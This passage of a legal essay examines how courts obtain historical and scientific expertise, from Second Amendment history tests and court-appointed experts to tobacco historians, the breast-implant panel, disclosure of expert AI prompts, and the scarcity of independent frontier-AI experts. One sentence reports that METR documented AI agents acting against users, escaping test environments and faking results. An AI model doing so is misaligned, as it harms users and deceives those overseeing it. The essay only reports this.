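| Hawaiian custom since a royal ban of 1833 | Banned deadly weapons, and later restricted carrying them | Longstanding dislike of private weapons | The Amendment means the same in every state |

The Court struck down the law 6–3 in June 2026. In dissent, Justice Jackson accused the majority of "protecting guns, not consistently preserving any principle of law", as the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026) reports. The majority's motive is hard to prove, but the inconsistency is easier to see. In *Rahimi* the Court described the old laws broadly, as ways of disarming dangerous people. If it had described the colonial laws equally broadly, as requiring permission to take a gun onto someone else's land, Hawaii would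 have had a much better case.

The majority can reasonably reply that the two laws differ in purpose, since a woman buying groceries isn't poaching deer. A historian could help with part of this dispute by finding out what land the New Jersey law of 1771 covered and whether anyone enforced it against people who were not hunting. But historical records can't settle how broadly a judge should describe the law.

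### *United States v. Bullock*

In 1992 Jessie Bullock got into a fight at a bar in Jackson, Mississippi. He shot an unarmed bouncer, fired into a crowd and killed a nineteen-year-old passer-by. He served about 15 years for manslaughter and aggravated assault. In 2018 prosecutors charged him with having a gun, apparently at home. Federal law bans anyone convicted of a serious crime from having one. Two months after *Bruen*, he asked Judge Carlton Reeves to dismiss the charge, arguing that the government could not show a tradition of disarming people like him for life.

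The prosecution answered in three and a half pages. It said the ban was part of the country's historical tradition but gave no examples. Neither side submitted a report by a historian, and no historian sent the court a brief.

In an order on 27 October 2022, Reeves asked both sides whether he should appoint a historian as a "consulting expert". *Court Historian* (Ernst, 2022) reprints part of the order, in which Reeves wrote that neither he nor the Supreme Court justices were trained historians, and that he knew the historical record only through other judges' opinions. An expert might help him find and sift through the authoritative sources on early gun laws. According to the ABA Journal's *In 'scorching' opinion, federal judge considers appointing historian to help him*, law professor Eric Ruben said that courts were already reading the same record completely differently.

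Reeves cited Rule 706, which Judge Warren had considered using in the hydrogen-bomb case. Under this rule the judge chooses the expert, whereas each side hires its own *party experts*. The procedure is as follows:

1. The judge, or either party, raises the idea. The judge may order the parties to explain why there should be no appointment and may ask them to nominate candidates.
2. The judge may appoint someone the parties agree on or anyone else, provided that the expert consents.
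3. The judge tells the expert what to do, in writing or at a conference that the parties can attend.
4. The expert reports any findings to the parties. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial, call the expert to testify and cross-examine.
5. Public funds pay the expert in a criminal case. In most civil cases the judge divides the cost between the parties.

Under Rule 706, both sides can still call their own experts, and Bullock's lawyers and the prosecutors could have challenged everything the historian told Reeves. The rule does not provide for a historian who advises the judge in private, so the term "consulting expert" was a poor fit.

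Both sides opposed appointing a historian. Bullock replied that the government had to prove the tradition, and that a court-appointed expert could not add to the record the parties had made. The government said the ban was so well established that nobody needed to explore its history in detail, and that hiring a historian in each of the 94 federal districts would be expensive. The cost is a fair objection to 94 separate reports, but many courts could have used one good report on the same federal law.

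Each side also had a tactical reason to refuse. Bullock would win if the record stayed empty and the judge took the burden of proof seriously, and the government would win if the judge followed other courts. A historian could only make either outcome less certain. Rule 706 does not require the parties' consent, so Reeves could have appointed one anyway, but he never did.

The government later sent Reeves more than 120 decisions upholding the ban since *Bruen*. When he asked, it conceded that none of those courts had appointed an expert and that no historians had filed briefs. In June 2023, Reeves (2023) dismissed the charge in *United States v. Bullock*. Congress had passed the ban in 1938, and the government had not identified a well-established analogue from around 1791 or 1868, when the states ratified the Second and Fourteenth Amendments. He refused to consider the argument that Bullock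 was dangerous because the government had raised it too late.

Reeves ruled, in 77 pages, that the prosecutors had not shown that early American legislatures disarmed people with serious convictions. He left open whether the legislatures had done so. His ruling covered only Bullock, and he openly disliked the Supreme Court's method.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, reversed Reeves's ruling in November 2024. It held that the Second Amendment analysis is "a legal inquiry", so the government could add legal support on appeal. The panel then accepted the argument that Bullock was dangerous, which Reeves had refused to hear. It relied mainly on *Rahimi*, which the Supreme Court had decided a year after Reeves's ruling, and on a 1790 law that punished murder with death. In March 2025, the court declined to rehear the case.

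### *Baird v. Bonta*

On 8 December 2022, six weeks after Reeves, a second judge, Kimberly Mueller, raised the same idea in Mark Baird's challenge to California's restrictions on carrying guns openly, which amount to a ban in the more populous counties. She ordered both sides to explain why she should not appoint an expert to collect and survey the historical evidence, and invited them to nominate candidates. She tentatively thought an appointed expert could be "more thorough, rigorous, and balanced" than the parties had been so far.

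It is not clear whether she ever appointed anyone. She eventually ruled for California without a trial. In January 2026 a US appeals court reversed part of her decision in *Baird v. Bonta* (VanDyke, Lee and Smith, 2026), with Judge Smith dissenting in part. The majority thought the historical record made the right to carry openly "unmistakably plain", according to JURIST's *US appeals court strikes down California's urban open-carry ban* (2026).

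That ruling did not last either. According to the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Amicus with Ninth Circuit in Open Carry Case* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, which covers Hawaii and California, withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Bloomberg Law's *California Open-Carry Ban Challenge Features High Court Footnote* (2026) reports that eleven judges heard arguments on 3 June. They appear not to have ruled yet, and California still enforces its restrictions.

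Mueller and the panel's majority read the history differently, and the panel did not have to defer to her reading. A trial judge who spends months building a careful historical record risks having three other judges start over. That risk discourages such work more than the cost of a historian does.

### Other ways of getting the history

Instead of appointing a historian, judges can rely on the parties' experts. A court in Rhode Island did this in December 2022, when it upheld a ban on large magazines partly because it found the state's experts more credible. The judge in another magazine case held a trial with twenty witnesses, including historians. Cross-examination can expose a weak claim about the past, but most people charged with gun crimes cannot afford experts.

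A judge can also do the historical research. Justice Scalia's opinion in *Heller* drew on the parties' briefs, outside briefs from academics and the Court's own reading. Reeves accuses the Court of "law office history", choosing whatever history helps one's case. The danger is greatest when a judge researches alone, because the parties may not learn which sources the judge used until the ruling is published.

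Historians can volunteer briefs as *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), outsiders to the case. The Supreme Court received more than 100 such briefs in *Bruen*, but a trial court may receive none, as Reeves found. Nobody cross-examines the people who sign them. In 1997 Scalia called briefs signed by many professors more a political exercise than an academic one.

*Bruen* recommends relying on the record the parties make, and Proctor (2025) defends this in *Are judges good historians?*. A historian faced with a gap in the evidence can say that nobody knows, but a judge has to decide, and so rules against whichever side had the burden of proof. Proctor adds that old laws are fairly easy to find in statute books. That is true of the texts, but it is harder to find out whether anyone enforced or resented the laws, which judges need to know in order to say that people accepted them.

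*Bullock* shows the drawback of relying on the burden of proof. A federal law that applies nationwide failed in one courtroom largely because the prosecutors there wrote a poor brief. David Counts, a federal judge in Texas, warned that the same law could be upheld or struck down depending on "how adept at historical research the Government's attorneys are".

Judge Roger Benitez used a simpler method in *Duncan v. Bonta*, a case about California's ban on large-capacity magazines. He ordered the state to list every law it relied on in a spreadsheet, with the dates of enactment and repeal and any court decisions about it, and he let the challengers reply. The list would not explain what the laws meant in practice, but both sides and the appeals court could check it. The Duke Center for Firearms Law has compiled a larger, public collection of old gun laws. Such shared collections seem more useful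 than having judges hire historians as clerks, as Saul Cornell, a historian of gun laws, has suggested, because a clerk works for one judge and the parties cannot see the clerk's work.

### Whether history is a question of fact

The choice among these methods depends partly on what kind of question history is. An *adjudicative fact* concerns the parties and events of one case, such as whether Bullock had a gun on 3 May 2018. A *legislative fact* is a general fact about the world that a court uses to decide what the law should be. On the usual view, whether American legislatures disarmed criminals in the 1790s would be a legislative fact.

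A party must prove an adjudicative fact with evidence that the other side can challenge, unless the fact is beyond reasonable dispute, but a judge may look up a legislative fact in a library. Appeals courts normally accept a trial court's findings on adjudicative facts unless they are clearly wrong, but tend to examine legislative facts afresh. A finding about the 1790s can set a precedent that affects thousands of other people, whereas a finding about Bullock's gun affects only him.

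Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer and longtime advocate of gun rights, argues in Reason's *Should Courts Appoint Historians as Experts in Second Amendment Cases?* (December 2022) that history is legislative fact and that judges should not appoint historians. In his view, judges must say what the law is and cannot hand that duty to experts. He thinks the government should lose if it fails to prove a tradition, and that a judge who hires a historian is doing the government's work for it. He would treat experts' reports like outside briefs and be wary of any historian who had joined a brief for the losing side in one of the Supreme Court's gun cases.

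Halbrook's main example is Michael Bellesiles, whose book *Arming America* argued that guns were uncommon in early America. It won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history. Critics then found that his evidence was unreliable and partly invented, and he lost both the prize and his post at Emory University. Halbrook writes that until the scandal, Bellesiles would have been the perfect candidate for a court to appoint.

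The example is a good warning against trusting credentials, but it doesn't support Halbrook's preferred method. The Ninth Circuit cited Bellesiles's book in an opinion and later had to remove the citation. No court had appointed him. If he had been a witness under Rule 706, lawyers could have questioned him under oath about his sources.

Halbrook is more persuasive about the choice of expert. Reeves's order drew heavily on historians who had criticised the Supreme Court, including two whom Halbrook calls partisan. A judge with strong views may appoint someone who shares them, and the appointment would make that person look neutral. But Halbrook's own way of screening experts has the same fault. Reeves cites a claim that most historians reject *Heller*'s reading of the Second Amendment. If that is right, excluding those who have said so in a brief would leave a small and unrepresentative group.

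Blocher and Garrett (2026), two law professors at Duke, take nearly the opposite view in *Applying History as Law*. They accept that the final question is one of law, but argue that a court must first find out what happened, and should do so as it would with DNA or economics. They say the parties should have a chance to present evidence, and trial judges should consider appointing experts when one side cannot afford any. In their view, appeals courts should respect the trial court's findings, or send the case back if there are none. In *Atkinson v. Garland*, the Seventh Circuit sent back a challenge to the ban on felons having guns so that the trial court could study the history properly.

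The best objection to their proposal is that if appeals courts had to accept each trial court's findings about the 1790s, the same federal law could be valid in Texas and invalid in Mississippi because two judges had believed different historians. Halbrook's classification of this history as legislative fact avoids the problem, and the Ninth Circuit has adopted it. But the classification only permits judges to do their own research. It doesn't make them good at it, and they can still hear from experts. The sensible approach is for trial judges to collect the evidence as Blocher and Garrett recommend, and for appeals courts to decide for themselves what it means.

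The two professors also see problems that no procedure would solve. Far too few historians seriously study early gun laws for one to testify in every case. Some of the best would refuse to answer the question, because historians do not usually look for a past law to match a modern one and are reluctant to infer much from the absence of a law, while less careful historians might be glad to testify. Blocher and Garrett conclude that if courts cannot find the facts reliably, the Supreme Court should reconsider tests that depend on them. The Court showed no intention of doing so in *Wolford*, where six justices applied the test confidently and described it as far more disciplined than weighing interests.

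### Historical tests and AI laws

No court appears to have applied a history-and-tradition test to a law because it regulates AI. Lawyers could argue for one under the First Amendment, or under the Second Amendment by claiming that AI falls within the word "arms".

The First Amendment route has some support. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024) a man wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark. Federal law bars registering a living person's name without consent, and the Supreme Court upheld that restriction by relying on the history of trademark law. But Justice Barrett objected that "a rule rendering tradition dispositive is itself a judge-made test", and Justice Kavanaugh thought such a law might be valid without any historical pedigree. A government can therefore use history to defend a restriction on speech, but the Court did not hold that a restriction without a history must fail, which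 is the rule that makes *Bruen* so strict.

History matters more when a government wants to remove a whole category of speech from protection, as it can with incitement and fraud. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to add violent video games for children to these exceptions, because California could not show a tradition of restricting such material. Courts would probably also refuse to add an exception for a state that banned chatbots from discussing some disturbing subject, but the state could still defend the ban under strict scrutiny, where preventing mass deaths is a very good reason. For a rule about what a model can do, courts would more likely use intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. The Supreme Court did so in January 2025, when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, without looking for an eighteenth-century equivalent.

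The argument that AI is an "arm" is much weaker. Its supporters could point out that the Second Amendment covers weapons invented after 1791. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a Massachusetts ruling that had excluded stun guns partly because they were new. Supporters could add that some models can attack or defend a computer network, and that the government once listed encryption as a munition.

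*Wolford*, however, defines an arm as a weapon that people customarily use for attack or defence, and people customarily use frontier models to write, program and look things up. A rifle that uses AI to aim is certainly an arm, but only because it is a rifle. The munitions list was an export rule, not an interpretation of the Constitution. *Heller* also leaves "dangerous and unusual" weapons unprotected. If a company stressed its model's power to attack, opponents could therefore reply that the model is a dangerous and unusual weapon. Stressing the model's everyday uses instead would show that it is not a weapon.

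Suppose a court accepted the argument anyway, and a developer challenged a law requiring companies to guard the weights of dangerous models. The government could cite founding-era town laws that limited how much gunpowder people could keep at home. Like the modern law, they restricted storage, and they protected neighbours from accidents. *Bruen*'s allowance for new technology would help to excuse the differences, so the modern law would have a fair chance of being upheld.

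A licensing law would have no such obvious historical analogue, but it might not need one. A footnote in *Bruen* allows licences for carrying guns if officials apply objective criteria and don't abuse them. In September 2026, according to RedState's *New* (2026), the Ninth Circuit extended this to buying guns. It upheld Hawaii's 30-day limit on handgun permits and its rule that some owners must bring new guns to the police for inspection. The vote was 6–5, and the dissenters thought the footnote covered only carrying, so an AI developer could not be sure which reading would prevail.

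A third historical test is more likely to affect AI regulation than either of these. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil case that had one in 1791. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an agency could not use its own judge to fine a man for securities fraud, because the claim resembled an old type of fraud lawsuit. An AI agency that fined a company for deceiving the public about a model's safety could face the same objection. The rule would still bind the company, but the agency might have to prove its case to a jury.

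Judges would also need general facts about AI in an ordinary challenge to an AI law, such as how well tests predict a model's behaviour. These would mostly be legislative facts, so a judge could look them up without hearing a witness, and other courts could repeat the answer. Courts can repeat a mistake about 1791 until someone corrects it, but even a correct statement about frontier models can become false within months, while later courts are still citing it.

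## Experts in tobacco, climate and breast-implant litigation

Reeves never appointed a historian in *Bullock*, so other lawsuits provide better evidence of how well an appointed expert would have worked. In tobacco and climate cases, the parties hired historians to explain what companies and the public had known. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed four scientists to review the medical research.

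### Historians in the tobacco cases

When a smoker sued a cigarette company over his lung cancer, the case usually raised the question of what the public and scientists had known about the danger when he started smoking. The companies hired historians to support two arguments. One was that people already knew of the danger, so the smoker had chosen to take the risk. The other was that scientists had not yet proved the danger, so the company had nothing definite to warn him about.

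In *Historians as Expert Judicial Witnesses in Tobacco Litigation* (2015), Ramses Delafontaine counted 50 historians who testified in 314 American cases between 1986 and 2014. The great majority worked for the tobacco companies. Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford, had counted about three dozen on the industry's side by 2006 and only a handful against it, including himself. Historians on both sides charged for their time, and some regular witnesses earned hundreds of thousands of dollars over the years. The companies faced the same historical questions in case after case and could call the same witnesses, while each smoker's lawyer had to find a historian willing to oppose them.

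Robert Proctor summed up the tobacco companies' position in the title of his 2006 article, *Everyone Knew But No One Had Proof*. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because people can suspect a danger before scientists prove it. But they leave out that in January 1954 the companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, telling smokers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer.

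In opinion polls from that year, about nine in ten Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only about four in ten believed it. A historian could make the public look well informed by citing only the first figure, or misled by citing only the second. Both figures are accurate, so checking a witness's facts would not reveal the omission.

Robert Proctor complained that the tobacco industry's historians relied heavily on newspapers and magazines and mostly ignored the companies' internal papers. David Rothman, a historian of medicine at Columbia University, argued more broadly in *Serving Clio and Client* (2003) that testifying is not really doing history, because historians in court have to narrow their inquiry to the questions that matter to the lawsuit.

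Historians who testified for the companies replied that the lawyers had asked them what the public could have known, and that newspapers were the right source for that. They added that an unpopular defendant is also entitled to accurate history. Both replies are reasonable, but the first also supports Rothman's objection. The lawyers had chosen a question to which the companies' secrets were irrelevant, so an honest historian could answer it correctly and still mislead the jury.

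When the US government sued the tobacco companies for racketeering, Allan Brandt, a Harvard historian, testified for the government about the companies' conduct. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for about 50 years. She could read internal documents that earlier lawsuits had forced the companies to release. These probably mattered more than any historian's testimony, because they showed, in executives' own words, what the executives knew.

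### The AI prompts in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*

When a company hands over its documents, there may be too many for a historian to read. The Conservation Law Foundation, a New England environmental group, sued Shell companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. The group hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science and co-author of *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), which compares efforts to cast doubt on climate change with the tobacco industry's tactics. Her assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the relevant documents, and she worked from that selection. She testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

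Shell asked for the prompts, or instructions, that Kaurov had typed into the model. CLF answered that there were only "search terms", which it had already disclosed. On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ruled for Shell, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) reprints at length. He held that the way Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her method, which the other side may examine. He doubted CLF's answer because Kaurov had referred to prompts in a declaration. He ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries, or to state formally, after a diligent search, that there were no more. The National Law Review's *The New Litigation Metadata* points out that the order did not cover everything the model had produced.

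CLF objected on 2 June, arguing that Farrish had applied too broad a rule, that Shell had never made a formal request and had filed its motion too late, and that the two sides had agreed not to demand such material (Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*). Shell replied that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (Kim, 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*).

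District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he considered the objection. On 20 November he rejected CLF's arguments and gave it until 18 December to comply. He added that Oreskes had to disclose the prompts anyway, because an expert's report must give the basis for its opinions and the prompts were part of hers. CLF may have little to hand over, because it had told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

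In September, Judge Anne Traum, a federal judge in Nevada, had taken the opposite view in a case about a man's detention at a jail. She compared an expert's prompts to online searches and protected them from disclosure because they would reveal the expert's thinking, but she ordered disclosure of the AI-written case summaries he had consulted (Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026)). Neither ruling binds the other court. The facts also differ, since the Nevada expert used AI for research and drafting, while Kaurov used it to decide which documents Oreskes would see. Disclosure seems right in her case because anyone can check the documents she cites, but not the ones excluded using the model.

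Even a complete set of prompts would not show whether the selection was good, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Reading a random sample of the rejected documents would be more useful. If none of 3,000 sampled documents were relevant, the arithmetic used earlier for drug trials would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 of all the rejected documents were relevant. A single memo can change a case, however, and a million rejected documents could still include almost 1,000 relevant ones.

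### How the breast-implant panel was chosen

In the 1990s hundreds of thousands of women claimed that silicone gel breast implants had made them ill, many with diseases of the immune system or connective tissue, such as lupus. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama managed the pretrial preparation of about 27,000 federal cases. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes the experts he appointed. It is a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

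In 1994, one manufacturer suggested a national panel of neutral experts. Pointer declined because it would be expensive and the science was changing quickly. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began looking for their own experts. The women's lawyers then asked Pointer for a national panel, since they trusted him and feared that a series of local panels would exhaust their resources. This time the manufacturers objected. As in *Bullock*, each side judged a proposal for neutral experts mainly by what it expected to happen if the proposal failed.

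Pointer approved the panel in May 1996 under Rule 706, and the search went as follows:

1. He appointed a selection panel of six, made up of a law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with a law degree and three medical doctors. They sold any shares they held in the companies involved.
2. With advice from Pointer and the parties, they settled on four fields. These were immunology, toxicology, epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) and rheumatology (the treatment of diseases of the joints and connective tissue).
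3. They spoke by telephone to hundreds of scientists over six months. They looked for active researchers, preferably full professors, who had not taken a position on whether implants caused disease.
4. They spent more than 100 hours searching the internet and databases for candidates' past testimony, public statements and financial ties, and asked colleagues about their reputations.
5. They required each candidate to sign a form certifying that he or she had no conflict of interest. One candidate, who had mentioned no conflict by telephone, then admitted to having testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee.
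6. They unanimously nominated one scientist for each field, and Pointer appointed all four by mid-September.

The members were Betty Diamond (immunology), Nancy Kerkvliet (toxicology), Barbara Hulka (epidemiology) and Peter Tugwell (rheumatology). Each had declined at least once before agreeing. The selection panel told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the members did not finish testifying until April 1999, more than two and a half years after their appointment.

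The search excluded everyone who had studied the effects of breast implants, which favored neutrality but lost a good deal of knowledge. One member knew the research on breast cancer but had never reviewed the studies of alleged problems with implants. This loss was acceptable because scientists in these fields share methods. An epidemiologist can tell whether a study of implants used a suitable comparison group without having done such a study herself.

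### What the panel found

Pointer asked the panel whether published research gave a scientific basis for concluding that the implants caused the diseases. He also asked whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's answer. The second question is valuable because a judge otherwise can't tell whether an answer reflects a consensus or one expert's opinion.

The panel's November 1998 report had one chapter by each member. Kerkvliet concluded that most of the animal studies showed no effect on autoimmune disease. Diamond thought many of the immunological studies were badly designed, but found no sign that silicone had caused a general abnormality in women's immune cells. Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. Tugwell noted that many of the women's complaints were common in the general population, and could identify no pattern distinctive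 of implants. These findings did not concern local injuries such as ruptured implants, which were the subject of separate claims.

Lawyers for both sides questioned the panel members under oath in February 1999. The women's lawyers asked for the members' notes and their messages to one another. Pointer ruled that the members had no special privilege and had to disclose even the notes they had written in the margins of articles. A scientist advising the Oregon court had been reluctant to face cross-examination because she expected to have to keep much more detailed records than scientists normally do. In April Pointer presided over eight days of videotaped testimony for use in trials across the country, which was meant to spare the scientists from testifying repeatedly.

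### The dispute over Tugwell

The questioning in February revealed that Tugwell had dealt with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants. In 1997 he asked the company to support a rheumatology conference. In November 1998 it paid him $750 to discuss arthritis medicines at a medical meeting, and the next month he signed an agreement to take part in one of its drug studies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. The women's lawyers asked Pointer to disband the panel and discard its findings.

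Pointer refused on 19 April, the day before the videotaped testimony began. He found Tugwell's work objective and blamed unclear instructions. The conflict form told members to report any new ties, but the selection panel that was meant to receive those reports had since dissolved. Pointer also said that he had meant to allow contact with the companies on unrelated matters. He still let the women's lawyers cross-examine Tugwell at length about his contact with the companies.

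The ruling on the report was sensible, because three other scientists had separately reached similar conclusions in their own chapters. But the problem was avoidable. A rheumatologist can easily have dealings with drug companies over two years, so a court needs to check for conflicts throughout an expert's service, not only at the start.

### What the panels cost and changed

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon went ahead with his own, much cheaper panel. He asked his cousin, a retired professor of biochemistry, to find advisers. The cousin had to find a rheumatologist in Seattle because most of those in Oregon had publicly endorsed an article denying that implants caused disease.

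| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Role of the four experts | Advised the judge on which evidence to admit | Testified on video for use in any trial |
| Time | About four months | Three years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | Almost $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the experts |
| Cost per case | About $1,100 | About $75 |

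Jones's advisers reported in September 1996, and that December he excluded the women's evidence that implants caused these diseases. He suspended his final judgment until the national panel reported. Hooper and colleagues note that later independent reviews agreed with both panels, so the cheaper Oregon panel gave roughly the same answer two years earlier. But lawyers could question the Oregon advisers only briefly, and complained that they knew too little about them. Findings meant for every court in the country probably needed the national panel's more expensive procedure.

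The national panel influenced trials less than Pointer had planned. Technicians were still editing the video in March 2001. There were early signs that the written report had encouraged settlements, but it is difficult to say how much, because the companies had been settling claims before the panel existed. The panel also caused some delay, as two New York judges decided in October 1996 to wait for its report before ruling on whether the women's claims could proceed.

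### Why judges seldom appoint experts

Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, who co-wrote the study with others, had earlier surveyed federal trial judges for the Federal Judicial Center's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993). About one in five of the judges who replied had ever appointed an expert, and about half of these had done so only once. Most judges thought an appointed expert could be helpful, but they said few cases needed one, and many were reluctant to interfere with how the parties presented their evidence. Judges also often realised too late that they needed help, and had trouble finding a suitable expert and arranging payment.

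Judges who did appoint an expert usually chose someone they already knew or found through acquaintances. The survey also found that the outcome nearly always agreed with the appointed expert's testimony. This is a good reason for caution, since a mistake by the court's own expert is very hard for the losing party to overcome.

Around 2000 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) set up Court Appointed Scientific Experts, a service that searched for qualified scientists when a judge asked for help and checked them for conflicts of interest. Pointer's selection panel had struggled to find such experts. It got useful names from the National Academy of Sciences but almost none from other professional societies, and it had to avoid the American College of Rheumatology, which had already declared implants safe in this respect.

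However, a search service cannot make scientists willing to serve. Many of the candidates for Pointer's panel had commitments years ahead, and some wanted no involvement in a lawsuit. A few saw little prestige in working for a court and would have preferred a request from the National Research Council, which scientists respect. Most of those who accepted were curious about the process or wanted to perform a public service.

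### What an appointed expert can settle

The breast-implant panel succeeded largely because Pointer gave it a defined question about cause and effect. The members could find most of the relevant studies and judge them by standards that other scientists accept. But they could not decide what legal consequences their answer should have.

Epidemiologists measure an effect of this kind by the *relative risk* (RR), the rate of disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 women with implants develop a disease, compared with 10 in every 10,000 without them. The relative risk is 1.5, and about five of the 15 cases would not have happened without the implants. On simple assumptions, the probability that the implants caused a particular woman's illness is

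(RR − 1) / RR

which here is one third. A plaintiff in a civil case must usually show that her claim is more likely true than not, so some courts require a relative risk above 2. Jones found that none of the 16 studies before him showed a risk high enough to prove causation under Oregon law. His epidemiologist had mostly approved of the scientific reasoning of the women's experts in that field, but Jones excluded their testimony anyway. The epidemiologist could assess the evidence for a given risk, but only the law could determine how large a risk was enough.

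Before a historian can advise a court on an analogy, someone must choose which past events to compare with the present. Experts on breast implants had a body of studies to review, but there is no agreed list of historical cases for an analogy and no accepted measure of how closely a steamboat resembles an AI model. One honest historian might choose steamboat boilers and another encryption, and both could describe their cases accurately yet lead the judge to opposite conclusions. Requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest would not reveal this difference.

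An appointed historian is therefore most useful on specific questions about the past, such as whether inspectors under the 1852 steamboat Act pressure-tested every boiler. He could also say what the records don't cover and, as Pointer asked of his panel, whether other competent historians would disagree. But he cannot settle how much similarity is enough for an old law's lesson to apply. The judge or the legislature must decide that, and should have to give reasons.

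A court could reduce the problem of selection by letting each side nominate source cases and asking the historian the same questions about all of them: what the danger was, what people knew about it, what the rule required, and whether anyone enforced it. That would bring in many of the inconvenient cases that Barnett wants people to consider. The historian should also be free to add cases, since both sides might leave out one that helps neither.

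## Finding independent experts on frontier AI

A judge deciding whether a lesson from steamboats or encryption applies to frontier AI needs advice from people who understand both current models and the historical case, and who are independent of anyone with a stake in the answer. Steamboat historians usually know the history and are independent, because AI companies have had little reason to hire them. People who understand current models are much harder to find outside the companies that build them. The *expert pool*, meaning the people who know the subject and are independent enough to advise a court or regulator, is very small for frontier AI.

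### Who knows the current models

In 2011 universities and companies hired about equal shares of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. By 2022 about 71 per cent went into industry and 20 per cent into universities, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Academics can learn a great deal from a model after its release, but a court considering a rule about testing before release also needs to know what unreleased models can do and how their developers test them.

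Few outsiders have that knowledge. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, is one of the main exceptions. It regularly tests models before their release, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, so a developer in a lawsuit over frontier AI may well have worked with METR already.

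Employees of frontier AI companies usually hold shares or options, and many keep them after they leave. Researchers elsewhere need grants, and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) is a large funder of AI safety research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Support can also come in kind. In March 2026 thieves stole one of METR's access keys and used $600,000 worth of a developer's models. ITPro reports that METR lost no money because the developer had given it the credits for free. Such a gift is not improper, since testers such as METR need to use the models, but it gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

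Many of the best-known scientists have also taken public positions. Tens of thousands of people signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If a court excluded everyone who had signed either text, it would lose much of the field's expertise, and the remaining candidates would tend to think the danger is exaggerated. People who have studied a danger for years normally have an opinion about it, so a signature should count against an expert much less than a shareholding does.

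It would be a mistake to look for one person who also knows the source case. Suppose that 1,000 people have inside knowledge of current models, that one in 20 of them is independent, and that one in 100 knows the history of steamboat inspection. If independence and knowledge of steamboats are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

1,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.5

A court that appoints a historian separately has about 50 candidates for the AI post.

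### The AI expert in *Musk v. OpenAI*

In spring 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to run it as a non-profit. Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, at $5,000 an hour (AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026)). He was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026).

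Local News Matters reported from a hearing in March that OpenAI did not dispute Russell's credentials but called his opinions merely personal views. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled separately on each of his four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and transformative | Allowed | He had studied AI for nearly fifty years, and the point was relevant to Musk's case |
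| Without more progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks | Allowed | The same |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | Allowed | His experience, and evidence of huge private investment |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Excluded | It drew on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which he did not adopt as his own, and might unfairly prejudice the jury |

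A state defending a frontier AI law would need the excluded opinion most, and the ruling would not necessarily keep it out of such a case. The jury in Oakland had to decide what OpenAI had promised Musk, and the judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks. The objection about prejudice is much weaker when the danger is the main issue. The objection to borrowed numbers would remain, because an expert has to explain how he reached his own estimate, and nobody has a reliable method for calculating the probability of human extinction. An expert who testified about how often a model completed a cyberattack in tests could at least show the data.

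OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that Russell had not assessed the company's structure or its specific safety policies, according to Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI*. The judge had already ruled that his evidence could help the jury. But a scientist without inside access can explain why AI might be dangerous and may be unable to say whether a particular company was careful. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

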